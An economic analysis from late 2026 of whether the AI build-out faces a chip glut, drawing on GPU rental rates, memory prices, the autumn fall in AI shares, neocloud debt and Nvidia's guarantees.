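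Amodei also called for laws that would block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved too. If governments adopted such laws, the labs could postpone several large training runs at the same time, and there might be no competitor to take over the chips.

After Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, chip industry sources told Liu (2026), in *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand*, that global demand for AI infrastructure would probably keep rising. Liu argued that the deciding factor was how quickly AI spread across cloud services, devices and industries. Companies can use existing models in many more ways than they do now, and this would need chips even if no lab trained a better model. But the sources work in an industry that profits from confidence in demand, and they spoke two and a half months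 before Anthropic delayed anything. Their view also applies much better to chips for serving customers than to chips for research.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November removes some demand more directly. Chinese AI companies have been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

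While chips are scarce, most owners should be able to find other customers, so Nvidia may sell just as many. The rule is riskier for a neocloud that borrowed to build for one Chinese customer where few others want to rent. If a surplus develops later, the loss of Chinese demand will make it larger. Chinese labs that lose access will still want computing power, but more of it will have to come from Chinese-made chips, and TSMC and the three large memory makers will gain little from those sales.

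## What prices, shares and debt show

By early December 2026, AI shares had fallen a long way and lenders were charging some neoclouds twice as much interest as others. Yet Nvidia's chips still rented for several times what they cost to own, and memory prices were still rising. A surplus of installed chips would have pushed both down. The prices suggest a shortage of money more than a shortage of users, but a shortage of money could also leave chip makers with unsold chips.

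### Rents for AI chips

Short-term rents for Nvidia processors react quickly when owners have machines to spare. There is no single market price, because each index follows different sellers and contracts:

| Processor | Measure | Date in 2026 | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Neoclouds' actual transactions | Mid-October | $2.74 |
| H100 | Median advertised rate | 12–18 October | $3.53 |
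| B200 | Implied price | 28 November | $9.52, up 4.7% in a week |
| B300 | Implied price | 28 November | $10.85, down 5.7% in a week |

Of the three chips, the H100 is the oldest and the B300 the newest. October figures in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) show that customers renting H100s paid 22% less than the typical advertised rate. However, the advertised sample was only 36 listings, and the two measures may cover different contracts. A widening gap would be more informative, because owners with idle machines usually offer private discounts before they cut their public prices.

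The November figures come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which also reported weekly gains for the H100 and the slightly newer H200. The B300's premium over the B200 fell that week from about 27% to 14%. One week proves little, but rents for the newest chips would be expected to fall if supply was growing faster than demand. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) warns against combining the implied prices with other rental measures, so the October and November figures do not form a trend.

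A B300 rented for the whole year at $10.85 an hour would earn about $95,000. A one-gigawatt site with 420,000 of them would earn about $40 billion, matching Cape Fear Advisors' figure for rentals of a few months. On the same basis, Epoch AI's cost estimates are roughly $2 an hour, or $3 if the equipment lasts only three years. Rents could therefore fall by more than 70% before an owner with every chip in use could no longer cover those costs.

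An old chip's rent can fall even when every chip is busy. Suppose a new processor does four times as much work per hour as an old one and rents for $12. Customers who can get the new one will pay at most $3 for the old one. If the next model does eight times as much work as the old one for the same $12, the old chip will rent for at most $1.50. Its rent falls in this example because newer chips do the same work for less money, even though nobody has built too many chips.

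In a shortage this limit does not apply, because customers cannot get the new chip and will pay more for whatever is available. The H100's weekly gain in November is therefore consistent with a tight market. In a glut, rents would fall for new and old chips together, by more than the improvement in the latest model could explain, and owners would start to offer shorter contracts and free months.

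Low rents would not remove many old chips from the market. An H100 and its share of a server draw a little over a kilowatt, so at Epoch's running costs, renting it out for 20 cents an hour would more than cover the cost of keeping it on. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins has told The Information that even Nvidia's V100 and A100, which date from 2017 and 2020, still earn strong returns, though CoreWeave has an interest in lenders believing this. If he is right, those returns help owners pay their debts, but old chips will also keep competing with new ones during a glut.

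### Memory prices

Large customers buy memory at contract prices, which they usually renegotiate each quarter. Traders and small manufacturers buy smaller lots on the spot market at the day's price. In a glut, spot prices should fall first, because sellers can unload surplus stock there immediately. Contract prices would follow at the next negotiation.

Contract prices for DRAM rose throughout 2026. The research firm TrendForce is the usual source, but two sets of figures carry its name. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gives rises that TrendForce took from press reports. TrendForce's own forecasts, collected from TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐* (2026), Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), are much lower:

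| Quarter | Rise in press reports | TrendForce's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 80% | – |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About 40% | 13–18% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | About 20% | 10–15% |
| First quarter of 2027 | – | 5–10% |
| Second quarter of 2027 | – | 3–8% |
| Third quarter of 2027 | – | 0–5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | – | 0–5% |

If the press reports are right, DRAM will cost about three times as much at the end of 2026 as it did in the first quarter (1.8 × 1.4 × 1.2 ≈ 3.0). The two columns may cover different products, or TrendForce may have badly underestimated the third quarter. Its 2027 forecasts imply that prices will rise another 8% to 31% by the end of that year, with no quarterly declines. Those forecasts deserve limited weight, since Micron expected milder cycles in September 2018, shortly before its sales began to drop.

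Slower price rises alone do not mean that supply has caught up. Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that shortages were getting worse while price growth slowed. Industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. A cut that large in total output would be extraordinary, so the sources may mean the memory left for ordinary customers after AI companies take theirs.

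Long-term agreements also hide some of the pressure on prices. 蘇 (2026) explains in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that some server memory contracts keep the price within an agreed range, so contract prices are rising more slowly than market prices. In a downturn, the lower end of the range would protect the seller, so contract prices would be a late sign of a glut.

The same article contains the clearest sign of inflated demand in any of these markets. Computer makers expect weak laptop sales but are still buying memory aggressively, because they expect it to be even harder to get in 2027. Lee and colleagues described this behaviour in 1997. Computer makers are therefore stockpiling some of the memory they buy, and will buy less than they use once they stop worrying about supply. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron could then face a surplus even if OpenAI and Anthropic buy everything they have promised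 to.

High memory prices can also reduce sales of AI chips, since a buyer with a fixed budget can afford fewer complete systems. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will take 68% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47% in 2026, while their total spending grows by 50%. On those figures, their spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9%, and Nvidia could hardly raise its sales by 75% in such a year.

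The 68% looks much too high, though. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At that price, the 121 million gigabytes in a one-gigawatt site would cost $2.9 billion to $5.3 billion. That is several times what all memory makers received per gigawatt in Bernstein's older estimate, but only about a tenth of the cost of the site. Servers also contain ordinary memory and storage drives, but these would have to cost far more than the high-bandwidth memory to bring the total to 68%.

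### Who gains when computing gets cheaper

When chip rents fall, customers who rent at short notice benefit first. If short-term rents had been 25% lower in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would have saved $1.25 billion, enough to turn its operating loss into a profit. But lower rents would not reduce the minimum payments it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so a competitor without such contracts could undercut it.

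A memory glut would help smartphone makers, whether or not they used any AI. According to 蘇, they have been cutting production because memory costs so much. The losses would fall on the owners of chips and memory plants, and on their lenders.

### The fall in AI shares

Nvidia's shares reached their highest price ever on 6 October 2026. By 20 November they had fallen 47.5%, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was down 17.9% and the broader S&P 500 was down 11.6%, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Several things had gone wrong in those six weeks:

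| Date | What happened | Market reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Investors worried about CoreWeave's debt | CoreWeave fell more than 15%, Dell 10%, Oracle 7% |
| 5 November | AI shares sold off after voters backed limits on data centres | S&P 500 fell 4.4% |
| 12 November | Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia | Nvidia continued to fall |
| 16 November | Altman spoke at Semafor's conference | Nvidia fell 4.1%, Nasdaq 2.5% |
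| 20 November | Anthropic had its first full day of trading; news broke of an inquiry into Nvidia's accounts | Nvidia fell 14%, Nasdaq 5.3% |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstated Huang | US shares had their best week in more than a year |
| 4 December | News broke that OpenAI was missing its revenue target | Nvidia fell 7.8%, Nasdaq 2.4% |

The figures for 5 November come from *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* by Stanciuc (2026), who connects the fall to the midterm elections two days earlier.

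Altman cannot have started the fall in share prices on 16 November. Associated Press' *More drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 was already down 0.7% by 9:53 that morning in New York, which was 6:53 in California. Constantin published her account of his interview half an hour after the market closed, when the index had already lost 1.9%. People who heard Altman live may have sold some shares, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026) does not mention him among the reasons for the fall. It cites Nvidia's results, due the next day, and general doubts about technology shares. Intel, Micron, Marvell and Arm each lost more than 6%.

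The market as a whole did not fall much after Altman's remarks either. Between the close on 16 November and the close on 4 December, the S&P 500 lost about 1.5% and the Nasdaq about 1%, with large swings in between. Most of the autumn's losses came before the remarks or on days with other news. His warning may have made investors more nervous about chip makers, but that effect can't be measured from share prices.

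Huang's troubles explain part of Nvidia's fall. He resigned after a scandal over his personal conduct, and investors did not know who would run a company that depended heavily on him. But Nvidia was already falling in October, before the scandal, and the shares of companies Huang did not run fell too. Investors were selling AI hardware in particular. In five days in mid-October, US memory shares lost 8.5% and AI data-centre shares 7.9%, while the S&P 500 barely moved, according to Goldman Sachs figures in 华尔街见闻.

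Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November. AI shares recovered some of their losses that week, though Troise (2026) described the market's swings as erratic in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) attributed the gains to investors looking for bargains and noted that the S&P 500 and Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008. Huang's return probably helped, but Nvidia's shares had also just become much cheaper after falling 14% in one day.

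The fall on 4 December is better evidence about demand. Nvidia had its own problems that day. Semafor reported that Nvidia would miss the deadline for its quarterly report, and senators had questioned Huang the day before about suspected diversion of the company's chips, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). But AMD fell 8.0% and Broadcom 7.8%, both slightly more than Nvidia, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Nvidia's late filing gave investors no reason to sell either competitor. AMD and Broadcom both expect to sell chips for gigawatts of OpenAI's capacity, so OpenAI's missed target is the more likely cause.

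Share prices can give early warning of a glut. Cisco's market value peaked in March 2000, about ten months before its sales began to fall. But investors also sell when interest rates rise or politicians threaten new rules, and they had already raised a false alarm about AI in late 2025, when many feared that the labs were buying too much computing power. Albergotti (2026) talked to several labs for *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* and found that by April 2026 they worried they had bought too little.

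### How a neocloud borrows

A neocloud usually begins by signing a customer to a contract to rent computing power for several years. It uses the contract to borrow most of the price of the chips from lenders, and often puts the chips and the loan into a separate company. The customer's rent goes first to running costs and loan payments, and the neocloud keeps the rest. If the neocloud stops paying, the lenders can take the chips and the contract.

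Lenders care about the customer at least as much as the hardware. Robbins told The Information that there would always be money to build for customers with strong credit ratings. According to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), this is why about 96% of CoreWeave's debt carries an interest rate of around 7%. Investors were demanding 15% to 16% on its plain bonds, which are not backed by any particular contract or chips.

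An invented example shows how much the rate matters. A neocloud buys $1 billion of chips with $200 million of its own money and an $800 million loan, which it repays in equal yearly amounts over five years. Its running costs include electricity and data centre space.

| Invented case, per year | Rent | Running costs | Loan payment | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% loan, customer stays | $300 million | $60 million | $195 million | $45 million |
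| 15% loan, customer stays | $300 million | $60 million | $239 million | $1 million |
| 7% loan, new customer pays 30% less | $210 million | $60 million | $195 million | −$45 million |

In the first case, the neocloud collects $225 million over five years, only $25 million more than it put in. Most of its profit depends on what the chips can earn after the loan is paid off, so their useful life matters a great deal. At 15%, it recovers its own money only if the chips go on earning for years.

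In the third case, the customer leaves after two years, when rents have fallen. The neocloud still owes about $512 million. If it cannot cover the $45 million annual shortfall, the lenders may take the chips and sell them. At 40% of their original price, the chips would bring in $400 million, and the lenders would lose $112 million. The market would already be weak, and each sale would push chip prices down further for other neoclouds with similar loans.

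A neocloud with many customers depends less on any one of them. The Information reports that Lambda has more than 10,000 customers in its public cloud business, which brings in about a third of the company's revenue. But small customers rarely sign the long contracts that lenders prefer, so a neocloud that wants to grow quickly has good reason to rely on a few large ones.

Financial trouble can also start before a data centre opens. Some customers pay only when the builder reaches agreed milestones, and insurers cover part of the risk of delay. Hoffman (2026) warns in *AI’s financial Jenga towers start to wobble* that one failure in such an arrangement can expose both lenders and insurers to losses. A late grid connection could cause such losses even while customers are still waiting for chips.

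### CoreWeave and Nebius

CoreWeave, a neocloud, has plenty of customers but still struggles to borrow. It had $104.2 billion of unfulfilled orders and signed more than $25 billion of new ones in the third quarter of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. But it made a net loss of $709 million in its latest quarter, as Duprey reported, and it plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on capital projects this year.

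In mid-October the price of bonds that CoreWeave had issued in April fell below 80 cents on the dollar, so a buyer could earn more than 15% a year if CoreWeave repaid them. Insurance against a default over five years cost 8.81% of the insured amount each year. If investors expect to recover 40% after a default, the usual assumption, that price implies a chance of default of:

1 − e^(−5 × 0.0881 / 0.6) ≈ 52%

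The real chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also want to be paid for taking the risk, but the number is still very bad for a company with more than $100 billion of orders. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson argues that CoreWeave can no longer borrow at 9%, and that growth makes matters worse for a company that borrows at 9% and earns 5%. If CoreWeave had to finance this year's whole spending plan at 15% instead of 7%, it would pay about $3 billion a year more in interest, slightly more than a year of losses at the current rate.

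Nebius plans to spend about $27 billion this year, according to iNews24. Its plans and CoreWeave's depend on lenders continuing to accept customers' contracts as security. Duprey notes that IREN, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, owes $4.43 billion more than it holds in cash.

### Nvidia's guarantees

A chip designer can help its customers borrow by promising to cover some of the lenders' losses. Nvidia has done this for OpenAI's data centre in Ohio with a guarantee worth roughly $105 billion, the figure Albergotti put to Altman on 16 November. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, describes it as a residual-value guarantee, in which the guarantor usually promises to pay the difference if equipment is worth less than an agreed sum at a later date.

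Albergotti asked whether Nvidia's guarantees were still as credible without Huang. Altman called Nvidia a "behemoth" and replied, "I think people still trust their guarantees very much". He had little choice but to say so, since the guarantee supports OpenAI's data centre. His answer is still reasonable, because at the current rate Nvidia makes $105 billion in profit in less than five months.

Used AI chips would lose value fastest in a glut, when Nvidia's sales would also be falling. Nvidia's guarantee and its commitments to suppliers total almost $500 billion, about seven and a half quarters of its current profit, and its profit would be much lower in a glut. Nvidia would not have to pay all of this at once and could resell some of the parts, but a lender should not treat the guarantee and the chips as independent protection.

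News since Altman's answer has tested that trust. According to Bomey, Reuters reported on 20 November that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Nvidia's accounting. The late quarterly report followed two weeks later. Lenders rely on a guarantor's accounts to judge its guarantees, though neither event shows that Nvidia would fail to pay. Nvidia also wants to make more guarantees, and *AI's future runs through credit desks* (Gul, 2026) describes its push to help arrange $500 billion of AI financing.

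### Lenders lose patience

Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, warned in December 2025 that data-centre construction could end in a glut and bankrupt some owners (Fortune, 2025). Lenders were still competing for deals at the time. Ten months later, Hoffman (2026) wrote in Semafor's *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* that lenders were growing noticeably more fearful and exasperated. The next day, Mills (2026) reported in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* that Wall Street seemed to be reaching its limit.

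When Albergotti asked Altman whether Anthropic's share sale would leave too little money for OpenAI's, Altman said the past year had shown "way too much investor demand and not enough supply". He was talking about demand for shares in AI labs. Lenders to data centres earn a fixed return at best, so they gain much less than shareholders if optimism about AI proves right.

The cost of borrowing has risen. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that the safest data-centre bonds yielded less than 5% at the start of 2026 and nearly 7% by November, and that bank analysts expect new issues to become much harder at around 8%. But part of this rise has nothing to do with AI, because AI borrowers have to offer more than the US government, which was itself paying more than 5% on ten-year bonds in early December. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates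 again that month.

The size of the fall in lending is less clear. Parekh (2026) reports in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* that worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. In 华尔街见闻, however, a Goldman Sachs trader blames enormous September bond sales by hyperscalers and chip companies for pushing up long-term interest rates. The two accounts may define AI debt differently, with Parekh's figure leaving out bonds that hyperscalers sell for general purposes. If so, money has become scarce for neoclouds and individual projects sooner than for the largest companies.

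Even the largest companies now need to borrow. Goldman expects hyperscalers to spend $1.2 trillion on capital projects in 2027 but take in only $1.1 trillion from their operations. They also pay dividends and buy back shares, so Goldman thinks they will have to borrow for at least 35% of the spending, or more than $400 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent more cash than its business generated for the first time in its history. Ma (2026) asks in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* whether there is enough capital for everyone's plans.

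Goldman warns that expensive credit could delay data centres and leave a gap in chip orders in 2027 and 2028. If lenders provided only half of the $400 billion that hyperscalers need, capital spending would fall by $200 billion, or 17%, unless the companies cut something else. At $50 billion per gigawatt, this would remove about 4 gigawatts of data centres from the roughly 30 that buyers seem to be planning for the year. If neoclouds also had to halve the 5 gigawatts they may add, the loss would be 6.5 gigawatts, more than a fifth of the total.

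Chip makers would then have a glut of chips while users still had too little computing power, because users would want as much as before but fewer data centres would open to provide it. Hock Tan of Broadcom has called capital the industry's biggest constraint, which is striking because he sells chips and could have been expected to name a shortage of them.

### Where the signals disagree

A loss of users and a loss of lenders would both hurt chip makers, but prices would move in a different order:

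| Price | If users want less | If lenders provide less | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rents | Fall early | Hold or rise, as fewer data centres open | High, with small moves in both directions |
| Memory prices | Fall as chip orders drop | Fall as chip orders drop | Still rising, more slowly |
| AI shares | Fall | Fall | Far below their October peak |
| Neocloud bond yields | Rise after rents fall | Rise first | Jumped in October |

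The autumn's events fit the third column better than the second, because CoreWeave's bonds collapsed in October while H100 and B200 rents were still rising in late November. Anthropic's returned chips, SpaceX's rent cut and OpenAI's flat revenue are evidence for the second column. If rents for new and old chips fell together for a month or two, the second column would fit better.

Chip rental prices are the best guide to whether too many chips are running today. They don't measure how many chips are in storage, and they could stay high even while chip designers lost orders because buyers couldn't borrow. Memory prices depend on demand for phones and computers as well as AI. Bond yields help in judging which neoclouds may soon stop buying, but they reflect general interest rates as well as the borrower's problems.

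Suppliers planning a factory for 2029 need a price that reflects expectations further ahead, and long rental contracts come closest to providing one. In October, long-term rates were between a quarter and just under half of the short-term rate. If a five-year contract simply averages the rents that both sides expect, those rates imply that rents will fall by about 40% to 80% a year. Some of that fall reflects the normal ageing of chips and some reflects a discount for customers who commit early, but the people signing these contracts clearly do not expect today's rents to last.
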